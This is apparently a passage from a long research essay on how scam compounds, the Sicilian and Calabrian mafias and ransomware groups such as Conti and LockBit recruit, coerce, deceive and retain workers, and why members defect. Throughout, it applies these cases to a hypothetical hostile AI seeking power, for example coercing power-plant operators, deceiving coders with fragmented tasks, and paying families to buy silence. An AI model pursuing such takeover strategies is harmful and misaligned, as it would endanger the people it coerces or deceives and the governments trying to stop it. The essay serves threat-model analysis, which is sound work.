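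The human rights office counts people as trafficked if recruiters deceived, coerced or threatened them, even if they consented. It says most of the workforce was deceived about the work or the conditions, but gives no percentage. The Associated Press reported that some workers in Cambodia knew they were signing up for something illegal. The Korea Times opinion article *How South, Southeast Asia fuel global cyberscam crisis* (2026) argues that kidnapping alone could not supply enough English speakers to keep the chats going around the clock.

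Many recruits were well educated. Of the 19 survivors OHCHR interviewed, 11 had degrees. The sample is small and includes only people who got out and were willing to talk, but AP (2026) also reported a UN migration agency warning that many victims are educated English speakers. Advertised jobs included programming, interpreting, sales and restaurant work. Some recruiters held several rounds of interviews and gave typing tests, which made the offers look genuine.

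About three-quarters of the 19 were recruited by someone they trusted or heard about the job from such a person. One man's recruiter was his roommate, and one woman's was her sister. Some of these intermediaries knew the offer was false, and others had been fooled themselves.

This is a problem for the withdrawal argument. Seventeen of the 19 entered the compounds in 2023 or later, when aid groups and journalists were already warning about them. Such warnings do little to protect someone who thinks he is applying to a restaurant. People could likewise know that an AI was hostile and still unknowingly accept a job from it through a friend. Once they arrived and learned the truth, though, the AI would need another way to keep them.

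### Quotas, debts and fear

Compound operators typically take workers' passports and lock the gates, and many also take phones. Survivors told OHCHR about managers who tortured members of low-performing teams in front of everyone at morning assemblies, held people underwater, or shut them in dark rooms for days. Some people worked 16 to 19 hours a day. Operators also told workers that the police would arrest them if they left, and some workers did face arrest after they got out.

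The operators charge workers for recruitment and living costs and fine them for missing targets, so debts can grow faster than wages. Most survivors received some pay, but none received everything the recruiter had promised. One survivor had to pay more than $3,000 to leave. Other operators demanded ransoms of $30,000 or more, and some made video calls so that families could watch the torture.

Output is easy to count because it is money. A Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract to earn $200,000 for the company, or about $133,000 a year. That looks close to the average, since OHCHR cites an estimate that the industry in the Mekong region makes over $43.8 billion a year, or about $146,000 for each of its 300,000 workers. But a Thai worker had a target of $9,500 a day, or more than $3 million a year. A target like that may be useful to the operator mainly because nearly everyone misses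 it and owes a fine.

Captives also helped bring in new captives. One survivor heard managers offer up to $2,000 for each recruit, and another had to find two replacements before he could leave.

### Raids and releases

In February 2025, about 7,000 people left compounds on the Thai-Myanmar border in just over two weeks. Observers told OHCHR that after raids, operators often resumed or moved their business and quickly replaced their workers. Cambodia then began a much larger crackdown. The Korea Times reported that on August 28, 2026, a Cambodian minister announced that no compounds remained, after authorities had raided 624 sites, detained 30,000 suspects and deported 58,266 foreigners. Amnesty International doubted that the industry was gone.

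Reporters who toured one empty compound found rows of desks, SIM cards and stacks of call scripts. The government had stored more than 3,700 computers and 11,000 phones from the site, according to Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026). Jacob Sims, a researcher on transnational crime, told Marketplace that operations could move to smaller sites in Cambodia and that others were starting up in Sri Lanka and Madagascar.

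Screening released workers could have shown what share had been held by force, but governments have mostly not done it carefully. AP quoted an anti-trafficking researcher who said Cambodia generally treats migrants found in the compounds as offenders. Few workers have received official help. The UN migration agency assisted about 3,500 victims in the region between 2022 and 2025 (UN News, 2026), roughly one for every 85 people in the estimated workforce.

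### When force pays

An employer that can threaten people still has to decide how much to spend on doing so. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) modeled this decision in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*. A worker chooses how hard to try, and his effort *e* is also his chance of success. The employer can see whether he succeeds, pays him if he does, and can punish him if he doesn't. The worker has no savings, so the employer can't simply fine him. The employer can also buy what the model calls guns, an amount *g* that lowers the worker's outside option from *u* to *u* − *g*. If *c*(*e*) is the cost of effort to the worker, and *c*′(*e*) is the cost of trying a little harder, the employer has to pay for each success

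*w* = *u* − *g* + *c*(*e*) + (1 − *e*)*c*′(*e*)

The last two terms compensate the worker for his effort and for the chance that he tries and fails. Each dollar's worth of guns lowers *w* by a dollar, but the employer saves that dollar only when the worker succeeds. On average, $1,000 worth of guns saves $800 with a worker who succeeds 80% of the time and $200 with one who succeeds 20% of the time. Employers therefore use the most force where they want the most effort.

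Better alternatives for the worker, by contrast, make coercion less profitable. The employer has to pay more for each success, so it settles for less effort, and force then saves it less. People with poor alternatives are both cheaper to hire and more profitable to coerce. The compounds' recruits fit this pattern, since almost half of OHCHR's 19 survivors had been unemployed or working part-time.

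A shortage of workers encourages coercion by making their output more valuable, but discourages it by improving their alternatives. In the model, coercion increases only if the first effect is larger. That could easily happen with turbine operators in a war, when electricity is especially valuable and most other power stations are out of action.

The model also suggests that coercion works less well where workers must learn skills useful only to their current employer, because a captive gains little by becoming more valuable to his captor. Much of the knowledge in a chip factory is of this kind, whereas scam workers can start from a script.

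### Guards, escapes and sabotage

Operators need people to stop captives from escaping. Survivors described workers who died falling from roofs and balconies during escape attempts. In September 2025, according to OHCHR, a Chinese court convicted traffickers for killing ten people who had disobeyed or tried to escape. With each such death, the operator loses a worker and whatever it paid to recruit him. Ransomware groups have also misled some software workers about who employs them, but a programmer who works from home can quit without having to escape.

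Guards have to be willing, or at least more willing than the people they guard, but they don't need rare skills. Suppose a hostile AI needs 100 turbine operators and finds only 11 volunteers. If it could seize another 89, each volunteer would have to supervise about eight captives, and untrained guards could watch the doors. Coercion would then have filled the jobs that wages could not. With cameras, the AI could watch every captive at once without getting tired, although it would still need people or machines to stop someone from walking out.

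The greater danger is that captives might sabotage the plant while they stay. If each of the 89 independently had a 1% chance of committing serious sabotage in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 59%. A scam worker who deliberately ruins a conversation loses the gang one victim, but a plant operator who ruins a turbine may shut down a data center for months, and the damage may look like ordinary wear. Threatening workers' families, as mafias do with defectors, would lower the odds, but only if the AI could tell sabotage from accidental damage.

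The compounds do show that people can be coerced into skilled work. Educated adults write persuasively, often in a second language, for people who beat them. Marketplace described a handwritten note on how to charm a victim, with instructions to imagine sharing a home with a yard, a cat and a daughter, which takes some imagination as well as obedience. But managers can count the results in dollars, mistakes do little harm, and a new recruit can soon replace a worker who fails. None of this is true of inspecting a generator. A hostile AI could more plausibly coerce people to write software that it can test line by line, or to carry and assemble parts under a camera, than to look for faults that only they would recognize.

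The compounds have also needed governments to leave them alone. OHCHR quotes the UN drugs and crime office's judgment that large scam centers "could not exist without some official complicity". Survivors saw police take payments from managers, and operators often knew about raids in advance. When Cambodia's government turned against the compounds under foreign pressure, tens of thousands of workers left within months. An AI without such protection would have to defend its site against rescue as well as keep the engineers inside, which would take many more armed people than confinement alone.

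## How mafias hold members, and when members defect

A member of the Sicilian Mafia lives at home, carries a phone and could go to the police at any time, whereas scam operators lock their workers in. A Mafia member may know who committed dozens of murders, so he can do his bosses far more damage by defecting than a cartel lookout can by quitting. Yet for decades almost no members talked to the police.

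### How bosses choose members

Gambetta's *Mafia* (2000) describes southern Italy as a place where people have long failed to cooperate even when everyone would gain. His earlier book *The Sicilian Mafia* presents mafiosi as businessmen who sell protection to people who can't trust one another. But mafiosi live in the same places, so they also need a way to trust one another.

One solution is to hire relatives, who may be loyal but not very good at the work. In *Mafia Organizations*, Catino describes a trade-off between admitting family members and attracting the most promising foot soldiers. In Sicily, Cosa Nostra's bosses favor talent. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mafia, The*, they pass over members' sons who seem unreliable, take promising delinquents from unrelated families, and distrust a member who wants to bring in many relatives.

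Defectors say that older members watch a young man for years, give him errands, and often have him commit a murder before they admit him. In the initiation, the sponsor pricks the novice's finger and mixes the blood with the ashes of a burning picture of a saint. The novice swears lifelong loyalty and silence, on pain of death. He may not tell even his blood relatives about the organization's affairs (Dickie 2014, *Cosa Nostra*).

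When police arrested the Palermo boss Salvatore Lo Piccolo in 2007, they found a typed list of ten rules among his papers. One barred anyone with a close relative in the police from joining. Under another, members who did not know each other could meet only through a third member who knew them both, which makes it harder for an undercover officer to get in.

In Calabria, the 'Ndrangheta builds its clans around blood families. A member's son can receive a junior title at birth, and families marry their children to each other to seal alliances. Recruiting from families gives the bosses less choice of talent, but they have known their recruits since birth.

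The criminologist Letizia Paoli argued in *Mafia Brotherhoods* (2003) that initiation differs from an ordinary job contract, which exchanges certain tasks for certain pay. The recruit takes on a new identity and promises to put the brotherhood before everything else, including his own family. In the participation condition, this raises *b*, the job's other benefits, and probably lowers the moral cost, since a man can come to see murder as a duty to his brothers. A hostile AI could copy the long observation of recruits, perhaps more thoroughly than any boss, but probably not the brotherhood.

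### Shared guilt

A recruit who has killed for the group can't easily go to the police, because he would have to confess. He and his companions hold evidence against each other. Gambetta wrote in a later book, *Codes of the Underworld*, that criminals can use compromising information much as medieval rulers used hostages. Members can trust one another because each could ruin the others.

This bond depends on how the state treats confessions. If a murderer who confesses still gets a life sentence, his knowledge of other people's crimes doesn't help him. If prosecutors offer a shorter sentence in exchange for that knowledge, the men involved in the most crimes have the most information to offer. Before 1991, Italian law offered mafia members very little leniency for cooperating.

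### Wages for prisoners' families

Long prison terms test loyalty more than anything else, so mafias pay the families of imprisoned members, and often the members' lawyers. Seized accounts show how bosses organize this. In 1989 police found a ledger of the Madonia family in Palermo, listing businesses and the sums they paid for protection. Lo Piccolo's papers also recorded extortion income, along with payments to members and to prisoners' relatives.

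The payments work as insurance. A man who expects his wife to receive money while he is in prison has less to fear from arrest, and once there, he knows the money will stop if he talks. But the payments cost the most in the years when the bosses can least afford them.

Suppose a mafia family has 60 members, of whom 10 are in prison. The 50 free members each bring in €30,000 a year, or €1.5 million in total. The family spends €20,000 a year on each prisoner's relatives and lawyer, which comes to €200,000, or 13% of its income. If police arrest another 20 members, income falls to €900,000 and the cost of support rises to €600,000, two-thirds of that income. The bosses then have to cut the payments, and prisoners whose wives are short of money have one less reason to keep quiet.

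A rich AI could keep up such payments more easily than a street boss, but it would still need a way to get money to families the police were watching.

### The Corleone faction's war

The Commissione parlamentare antimafia's *Collaboratori e testimoni di giustizia* (2020) calls Leonardo Vitale the first mafia pentito. He began talking to the authorities in 1973, but they dismissed him as mentally disturbed, and the Mafia later killed him. The commission describes his case as the state's first failure toward people who cooperate. Other members considering cooperation could see that the state would neither believe nor protect them.

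A war inside Cosa Nostra changed this. In 1981 a faction led by Salvatore Riina, from Corleone, murdered two of Palermo's most powerful bosses, Stefano Bontate and Salvatore Inzerillo. Over the next two years it killed several hundred people, including the bosses' allies and relatives, and men who had surrendered or changed sides. It often used members of the victims' own mafia families to set up the killings.

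Tommaso Buscetta, a well-connected member on the losing side, had moved to Brazil. Riina's men killed Buscetta's brother and other relatives in Italy, and two of his sons disappeared. After Brazil extradited him in 1984, he explained the organization's structure and rules to the Palermo magistrate Giovanni Falcone. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), he knew firsthand about 121 murders, and his evidence helped convict more than 300 mafiosi in the mass trial that ended in Palermo in 1987. The court sentenced Riina, who was still in hiding, to life in prison.

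In the participation condition, a danger that a person faces either way cancels out, and Buscetta's reasoning follows from this. "We will kill your family if you talk" keeps a man silent only if his family is safe while he stays silent. Riina had already killed much of Buscetta's family, and Buscetta could have expected the rest to be in danger whatever he did, so the threat that kept other members silent no longer worked on him. Buscetta said that he hadn't betrayed the Mafia, and that Riina's men had abandoned its values. This was a convenient claim for a defector, but others on the losing side soon defected too.

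### The murders of 1992 and what followed

Riina responded to defections by killing defectors' relatives. In 1989, after the heroin chemist Francesco Marino Mannoia began to cooperate, gunmen shot his mother, sister and aunt. Vigna (2005) writes that dozens of murders of collaborators and people close to them forced parliament to pass a law protecting them.

That 1991 law set up a commission to decide who gets protection. *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991* (1991), the text of the law with its later amendments, requires officials to consider the criminal group's power to intimidate people locally when they judge the danger. Under a second law that year, a mafia member who cooperated could get 12 to 20 years instead of life, or a third to a half off other terms.

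In January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld the main convictions from the mass trial. In May the Mafia killed Falcone by blowing up the motorway under his car, and 57 days later a car bomb killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino. The government sent soldiers to Sicily and moved hundreds of mafia prisoners to harsh, isolated prisons under a rule called 41-bis, which cuts off most outside contact. In January 1993 the police caught Riina with help from a former member, Baldassare Di Maggio.

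More members defected, including some who had been on the winning side. The Interior Ministry (Ministero dell'Interno) counted 489 pentiti from all of Italy's mafias in August 1993 (Clough, 1993, *Mafia 'struggling' as police fight back*). Its figures for 2000 and 2010 come from Blitz Quotidiano (2011). The later figures come from official reports to parliament: the Servizio Centrale di Protezione's *Relazione al Parlamento sulle speciali misure di protezione* for 2012, and the ministry's *Relazione sui programmi di protezione* (2017) and *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025).

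| Date | Pentiti, all mafias |
|---|---|
| August 1993 | 489 |
| 2000 | 1,110 |
| June 2010 | 957 |
| December 2012 | 1,059 |
| December 2015 | 1,253 |
| June 2016 | 1,277 |
| June 2024 | 753 |
| December 2024 | 707 |

These figures are the numbers of pentiti under state protection on a given date, though the 1993 figure may include people without formal protection. They don't measure how many defected that year. In 2024 the commission provisionally admitted 71 pentiti and ended protection for 207, so the total fell even though people were still defecting. Because the ministry's funds had been cut, only two pentiti left the program with the usual lump sum in the second half of 2012, and others may have stayed in the count as a result.

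New defections seem to have slowed. The commission admitted 57 people in the second half of 2012, compared with 71 in all of 2024.

### Violence, the state's offer and prison

By the end of 1992, members had three new reasons to leave: their own bosses' violence, the laws of 1991, and 41-bis. The choice facing a hypothetical prisoner illustrates how the three combine. He is serving life, which he expects to mean 30 more years, and cooperating would cut that to 15. He sees a one-in-five chance that his old companions will kill a relative if he talks, which he would consider as bad as 100 years in prison. The expected loss from talking is equivalent to 20 years in prison and the gain is 15, so he keeps quiet.

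- If the state hides his family and reduces the chance to one in twenty, the expected loss falls to 5 years and he talks.
- If each year under 41-bis feels like a year and a half in an ordinary prison, and cooperating gets him out of it, he gains the equivalent of 30 years, and he talks even without protection for his family.
- If his boss seems just as likely to kill his relatives when he stays loyal, talking adds no danger, and he talks.

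The cases fit this fairly well. Buscetta talked seven years before the protection law and eight before 41-bis, so violence by the bosses must have been enough to make some members defect. Giuseppe Marchese, who began cooperating in 1992, had killed a fellow prisoner on Riina's orders and planned to claim that it was a spontaneous fight. Riina had the victim's brother murdered the same day, which ruined that defense and left Marchese facing a life sentence despite his loyalty.

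It is much harder to tell why the hundreds who followed defected, because the possible causes arrived within about two years of one another. *Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2014) compared Italian data from before and after the 1991 program and found that the program seemed to have strengthened both deterrence and prosecution, with an effect that depended on how efficient the courts were. But 41-bis and the 1992 crackdown came in the same period, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the program caused all of the change.

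The bosses' violence against relatives probably also frightened some members into silence. In 1993 Mafia members kidnapped the 12-year-old son of Santino Di Matteo, who was giving evidence about Falcone's murder. They held the boy for more than two years and then strangled him. But the killing also showed members that they could not rely on the Mafia to spare children. Giovanni Brusca, who had detonated the bomb that killed Falcone and ordered the boy's murder, became a pentito after his arrest in 1996. He left prison in 2021 after 25 years.

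Many Italians thought such bargains too generous. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported suspicions that the police had ignored it when protected defectors, including Di Maggio, went back to killing rivals. The head of parliament's Anti-Mafia Commission said that magistrates could check the statements of 20 or 30 collaborators, but not those of about 1,000. In 2001 parliament tightened the rules, requiring pentiti to tell everything they knew within 180 days and serve at least a quarter of their sentence.

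Life under protection offers little reward. In 2024 the Ministero dell'Interno spent about €52 million on pentiti and their relatives, roughly €72,000 for each pentito. Much of that paid for rent and lawyers, and the monthly allowances came to about €450 per protected person. Only 14 pentiti found a job that year. The hardest part of leaving a mafia may be that the whole family has to leave its town. Psychologists in the program see children with what they call uprooting syndromes, and some children arrive speaking only dialect.

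But €72,000 a year for a useful defector is very cheap for a government fighting for its survival. A hostile AI's workers might be less willing to accept the offer if they thought the AI could find them even after they changed their names. The AI would lose that advantage if, like Riina, it also killed people who had served it well.

### Family ties and the 'Ndrangheta

The 1991 laws and 41-bis applied to the 'Ndrangheta too, but for many years it had far fewer defectors than Cosa Nostra. At the end of 2012, 279 pentiti were from Cosa Nostra and 126 from the 'Ndrangheta. The Camorra, a looser collection of clans around Naples, had 456.

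Kinship is the usual explanation for why fewer Calabrian than Sicilian mafiosi testify, and Paoli made a version of this argument. Whereas a Sicilian who testifies mainly sends colleagues to prison, a Calabrian may have to send his father, brothers and cousins. His wife and mother may also belong to the clan's families and refuse to go into hiding with him. Giuseppina Pesce, from a powerful clan in the town of Rosarno, began cooperating in 2010, stopped the next year under pressure over her children, and then resumed. Her evidence helped convict members of her family.

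The 'Ndrangheta also had a war, in which clans in and around Reggio Calabria killed more than 600 people between 1985 and 1991, but it produced no defector comparable to Buscetta. Part of the reason may be that the protection law came only at the end of the war. But a man whose cousin had been shot by another clan also still had his own clan to protect him and help him take revenge, whereas in Palermo the killers might belong to his own mafia family. If this difference mattered, members can tolerate a great deal of violence from outside, but violence by their own bosses destroys their loyalty.

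The gap between the two organizations has almost closed, however:

| Date | Cosa Nostra | 'Ndrangheta |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 279 | 126 |
| Around the end of 2018 | 258 | just under 200 |
| December 2024 | 143 | 126 |

New cases were already nearly equal in the second half of 2012, when prosecutors in Calabria proposed 14 people for protection and those in Sicily proposed 13, although an office's cases may not all come from the local mafia. Cosa Nostra's lead in 2012 may therefore have been due in large part to defections in the 1990s, after Riina's war and the state's response to it.

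The comparison has other weaknesses. The ministry classifies pentiti by the organization they belonged to or gave evidence about, so some were never members. Both organizations are secret, and estimates of several thousand members each are too rough to calculate defection rates from these counts. Prosecutors also concentrated on Sicily first, so some Calabrians may have stayed silent in the 1990s because they had not yet been arrested.

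Kinship has probably made defection rarer, but it doesn't prevent it once the police apply enough pressure. Women seem to be somewhat more common among the Calabrian defectors, with 7 of the 126 at the end of 2024, compared with 2 of the 143 from Cosa Nostra. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that wives and daughters, whom the bosses never selected, learn the secrets of a family business.

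### Leaders in prison, new members outside

Defectors did great damage to Cosa Nostra's leadership. Riina died in prison in 2017, and the other leaders of the 1992 campaign were eventually arrested or killed. Police made some arrests without a pentito's tip. They found Bernardo Provenzano, Riina's successor, in 2006 by following deliveries to his hideout. Matteo Messina Denaro, the last of the fugitives, stayed free until 2023. In Calabria, a court convicted more than 200 people in November 2023 after a mass trial that relied on dozens of pentiti.

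Provenzano seems to have learned from Riina's mistakes. He kept murders to a minimum, avoided attacks on the state, and tried to settle disputes by negotiation. In 2025 the Direzione Investigativa Antimafia, Italy's anti-mafia police agency, described a similar change across the country. According to the Jerusalem Post, the agency found that mafias were giving up violent turf wars to cooperate on drug trafficking and money laundering, and that the 'Ndrangheta was concentrating on public works. Less violence means fewer dead members to replace, and may also give fewer members a reason to defect.

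The ages of the pentiti show that mafias kept recruiting after 1992. Of the 707 under protection at the end of 2024, 239 were 40 or younger, so they were at most eight years old when Falcone and Borsellino died. They must have become involved after the great wave of defections, although the ministry doesn't break the ages down by organization. In February 2025 police arrested well over 100 suspected members and associates of Cosa Nostra in Palermo, including young men. Investigators recorded one boss complaining that today's members were of poor quality and turned pentito as soon as they were arrested.

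His complaint suggests that Cosa Nostra can still find people, but has more trouble finding the kind it used to select. Nobody has published a count of new initiates, so it is unclear how much smaller or weaker the organization has become. Defection removes few members. Even if all of Italy's mafias together had only 10,000 members, the 71 new pentiti of 2024 would be 0.7% of them. By comparison, Mexico's cartels lose about 7% of their members a year to death and prison in the model described earlier.

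A single defector matters because of what he knows. A hostile AI could tell its couriers little about its operations, but the engineers at its power station would know how to shut the plant down. That knowledge would be very valuable to a government, which could offer to hide their families in exchange for it.

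## How ransomware groups hire skilled workers

Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware group, found programmers through ordinary job websites, whereas Cosa Nostra watches young men for years before admitting them. Conti's workers had skills that cartels seldom need. Because they used false names and many worked from home, Conti could not hold them by force, as scam compounds do with their workers, and had to rely mostly on pay, persuasion and lies.

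Conti's treatment of its staff is better documented than that of most criminal employers because someone leaked its internal messages in February 2022. In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 168,000 messages that members had sent under 463 aliases since June 2020. Some messages are missing or encrypted, and managers may have exaggerated to one another.

### Recruiting on job websites

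Conti had a personnel department that searched Russian job sites, interviewed candidates online and passed the promising ones to technical managers. According to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022), its main source was headhunter.ru. The group's leader, who used the name Stern, did not allow staff to advertise programming jobs there. Conti instead bought software that gave it unauthorized access to the site's CV database. Recruiters emailed candidates directly and complained about how many unsuitable ones they had to sort through.

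Stern also offered employees a bonus for referring coders, equal to the newcomer's second monthly salary and paid only if the newcomer stayed more than a month. Recruiters also took candidates from rivals. When the ransomware group REvil advertised for hackers on a criminal forum, applicants posted their contact details publicly, and Conti sent them offers.

Some applicants were unlike the young and reckless recruits that gangs in Rio relied on. One programmer said he had been developing software since 1980. Another applicant, who had worked in security testing, broke into Conti's chat server to ask Stern for a job.

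Many advertisements described the work as legal. Gray and colleagues found that someone using the name IT_Work offered jobs to web developers, data analysts and designers on criminal forums in 2021, apparently on Conti's behalf. Conti also hired people to phone victims. Trellix's *Conti Leaks* reports that recruiters told these callers they would be working for a foreign online store. The callers had to be 18 to 25 and speak good English, and they earned $450 to $500 a month, with paid holidays.

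### Low pay and high turnover

A manager who called himself Mango told Stern that Conti had 62 employees on July 18, 2021, and 87 salaried employees on July 30. Most earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, according to Krebs on Security (2022), the journalist Brian Krebs's news site. Mango complained that forum users who saw an advertised salary of $2,000 accused Conti of "recruiting galley slaves". He told them that good coders could make $5,000 to $10,000.

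Gray and colleagues quote another of Mango's messages, which gives the monthly payroll of the teams he managed. Dividing each total by the number of people gives the average pay:

| Team | People | Monthly payroll | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineers, who take software apart to see how it works | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
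| Intelligence on victims | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team, including one person yet to start | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| All | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Doubling pay for everyone on Mango's teams, which were only part of the organization, would have cost about $1.8 million a year. The cryptocurrency analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that victims paid Conti at least $180 million in 2021. When Conti split a ransom with an affiliate, it most often kept 20%. If it had split every payment that way, its share would have been $36 million, and the raise would have taken about 5% of that. Managers earned much more than these workers. Gray and colleagues traced about $1.2 million to addresses belonging to one manager, Tramp.

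Conti could have paid its coders more but chose not to, and it lost workers as a result. Krebs on Security found that the group struggled to keep programmers, testers and administrators, and constantly had to recruit new ones. Employees complained of working for days without sleep while managers ignored their requests for time off. One manager described testing the group's malware as easy but monotonous. Rival groups also approached some of Conti's best people.

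Conti's managers also fined coders for poor work and put part of the money toward an employee-of-the-month award worth half a month's salary. According to Check Point Research, the fines did not motivate people enough, so managers began threatening to fire them. Such a threat would have little effect on a captive who wanted to leave, so it suggests that at least some of Conti's staff wanted to keep their jobs.

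Low pay was also a security risk. In August 2021 a disgruntled affiliate, m1Geelka, posted Conti's training materials and some of its server addresses on a forum. ThreatDown's *Ransomware turncoat leaks Conti data, lifts the lid on the ransomware business* reproduces a translation of the message, in which m1Geelka mentioned a payment of $1,500 and complained that the bosses "recruit suckers and divide the money among themselves".

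Wages could stay low partly because the work was fairly safe in Russia. Trellix quotes a member who believed that Stern was close to the FSB, Russia's security service, and that without his influence Russian police would have arrested them all, as they had arrested members of REvil. Trellix concluded that Conti worked closely with the government. The Intercept judged that the group was independent, although the FSB seems to have asked for its help at least once. In either case, the Russian state left Conti alone for years, which kept the expected harm in the participation condition small. A hostile AI could expect such tolerance only from a government that had decided to work with it.

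### When misled coders learned the truth

Some of Conti's programmers did not know what they were building. An interviewer told one applicant that the company made software for penetration testers, the specialists whom firms pay to look for weaknesses in their networks. Another programmer, Zulas, had apparently written the control system for Trickbot, the malware Conti used to get into victims' computers. He was proud of his code and even mentioned his real name. When his manager said that half the world had seen his project, Zulas did not understand, and asked why the team worked so hard to hide its members' identities. The manager told him that he was working on a system for analyzing advertisements.

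Other employees had similar doubts. They wondered why Conti paid them in cryptocurrency, why they could communicate only through encrypted messages, and why nobody would tell them the company's name. Managers lied or gave vague answers. Gray and colleagues found no sign that Conti set up front companies to make the story more convincing.

Stern told another Conti member that a coder might work on one module for a long time without seeing the whole project. When the coder realized what it was for, Conti offered him a raise. By then he had worked many hours and nothing bad had happened to him, so he assumed he had little to fear. Stern said the only reason left to go to the trouble of quitting was a moral one, and he implied that most people stayed.

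His account fits the participation condition. Take a hypothetical coder who earns $2,000 a month from Conti and could earn $1,700 in a legal job. When he learns the truth, he would need $400 a month to make up for his moral objections and $200 for the risk of prison. That makes the job worth $1,400 to him, so Conti has to raise his pay by more than $300 to keep him. If a year without trouble has convinced him that $50 is enough for the risk, a raise of just over $150 will keep him.

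Deception also makes the raise cheaper. Suppose Conti needs 100 such coders and 40 of them eventually find out the truth. Paying those 40 an extra $300 a month costs $12,000 a month. If Conti told everyone the truth at the interview, it would have to pay the extra $300 to all 100, or $30,000 a month, and it would lose the people who would never have applied had they known.

But the only evidence that most stayed is the claim of one boss, who had designed the system and had an interest in believing that it worked. No one has counted how many coders learned the truth or how many of those quit. Check Point Research also found members who admitted that they were afraid or wanted to get out, and one who wrote that the job had taught him that "dreams can come true".

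Conti's high turnover means that Stern's method did not give it a stable workforce. The turnover doesn't refute Stern, though, since people also left because they were tired or badly paid, and managers fired many others after security breaches. Someone who left for moral reasons might not have told an anonymous criminal employer why.

Conti was stingy with its coders, so it probably would not have offered them a raise if they had been happy to stay for the same pay. The truth seems to have bothered a good number of them, but not so much that a modest raise had no effect. People who refused the dishonest job in the Zurich experiment did so before they started. Quitting Conti was harder because the coders had to give up an income and colleagues they already had.

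Workers could also distance themselves from the harm. Conti had a rule against attacking healthcare, and one of its main developers told a possible affiliate to leave a sports clinic alone. Yet on May 14, 2021, Conti attacked Ireland's public health service, and hospitals had to cancel many outpatient clinics. Two months later, Conti's payroll was growing. The well-publicized attack evidently didn't stop programmers from joining, although many of the new hires may not have known they were joining the group responsible.

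A hostile AI could copy this method by giving each programmer a small piece of a larger system and offering a raise to anyone who became suspicious. But Stern's reassurance would be much less convincing if the employer were killing people, because a coder who found out would have reason to fear for his own family.

### How Conti ended

On February 25, 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti announced its full support for the Russian government and threatened to attack the critical infrastructure of Russia's enemies. It softened the statement within hours. On February 27, a Twitter account named ContiLeaks began publishing the group's messages.

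Conti was in trouble before it said anything about the war, and the leaker was reportedly a Ukrainian security researcher, not an employee. The group's problems and the leak therefore don't show that its members deserted over the war. Stern had stopped answering messages in mid-January, and the group was having problems with salaries. On February 21, a member called Frances told the staff that the boss had disappeared, apparently because the group had attracted too much attention, and that the emergency reserve had not covered the last payroll. Frances asked everyone to take two or three months off and erase their traces, and promised that they would eventually get their back pay.

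Conti could not pay its coders because one man had gone into hiding, even though it had taken at least $180 million the year before. Some of its work continued, and The Intercept counted nearly two dozen new posts about victims on its site after the notice. Check Point Research predicted in March that Conti would "in all likelihood rise again".

Conti closed its last public sites in June 2022, a month after the US government offered $10 million for information on its members. Many of its members kept working, and security researchers later linked former members to several other groups, including Royal and Black Basta. Researchers believe that Black Basta's leader was Tramp, the Conti manager who had made about $1.2 million. In the leaked Conti messages, Tramp told a subordinate that he had been in the business for more than 15 years, according to another Krebs on Security (2022) article.

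Black Basta suffered a similar leak in February 2025, when an anonymous person published about 200,000 of its messages, apparently because the group had attacked Russian banks. By then it was naming few new victims. Both leakers objected to whom the groups supported or attacked, but there is no clear sign that many workers left either group for that reason.

Conti had grown out of earlier groups. After the authorities shut down the Dyre operation in 2015, its remaining members moved to Trickbot. About 18% of the aliases in a separate leak from Trickbot also appear in Conti's messages. After police took down the Netwalker group's website in January 2021, a Netwalker account appeared on Conti's chat server, and Trellix thinks Netwalker's affiliates may have joined Conti.

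### Losing the places to advertise

Ransomware groups used the hacking forums XSS, Exploit and RAID to find affiliates. In May 2021, affiliates of a group called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down for six days. President Biden threatened to act against ransomware groups. The three forums then banned ransomware advertisements within about two days of one another, according to The Record's *Three major hacking forums ban ransomware ads*. The administrator of XSS called the ransomware community greedy and toxic, but he presumably also worried about the attention the attack had drawn.

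When DarkSide announced that it was closing, it said that someone had seized its servers and emptied the account it used to pay affiliates (Krebs on Security, 2021). The Record noted that this might have been an exit scam, in which a group keeps its money and pretends to have lost it. The affiliates had no way to find out whether DarkSide's explanation was true.

The bans mattered most to groups that had few affiliates. REvil and Avaddon already had large networks, so they stopped advertising and said they would work with existing partners and people those partners recommended. Two smaller groups, Ako and Everest, appeared to shut down the same weekend.

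Recruiters soon found ways around the bans. That same month, the former leader of the Babuk group started a forum for ransomware, which became RAMP. In June, weeks after the bans, IT_Work began posting on XSS and Exploit and got around them by advertising what looked like legal jobs. Conti's payroll grew by 25 people in twelve days that July. After a security firm exposed some of its infrastructure in November, Conti openly advertised on RAMP for hackers and people who could write convincing phishing emails. Recruiting also continued in more private channels, as CrowdStrike's *DarkSide Pipeline Attack Shakes Up the Ransomware-as-a-Service Landscape* had predicted.

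Even Everest, or at least a group using its name, came back. In 2026 it demanded 10 million Swiss francs from the train manufacturer Stadler Rail, which refused to pay.

A government could try to stop people from working for a hostile AI by closing the forums where the AI advertised. Ransomware groups' experience suggests that this would slow down a new employer more than one whose existing workers could recommend friends. An AI might not need forums, since it could write to people directly.

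### LockBit before and after the police

LockBit, which appeared in 2019, relied on affiliates, who kept most of each ransom, instead of a large salaried staff. In February 2024 police from several countries seized its website and internal systems in an operation named Cronos. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published by the British agency that led the operation, describes what happened to 194 affiliates whom investigators identified in the group's records:

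- 148 had built attacks, which means they had prepared a version of the software for a particular victim.
- 119 had negotiated with victims.
- Of those 119, 39 appear never to have received a ransom, and neither do the 75 who never negotiated.

Affiliates paid thousands of dollars to join, but only about 80 of the 194, or 41%, seem to have earned anything. Like Chicago's foot soldiers, many seem to have accepted poor odds because a few people were earning a lot.

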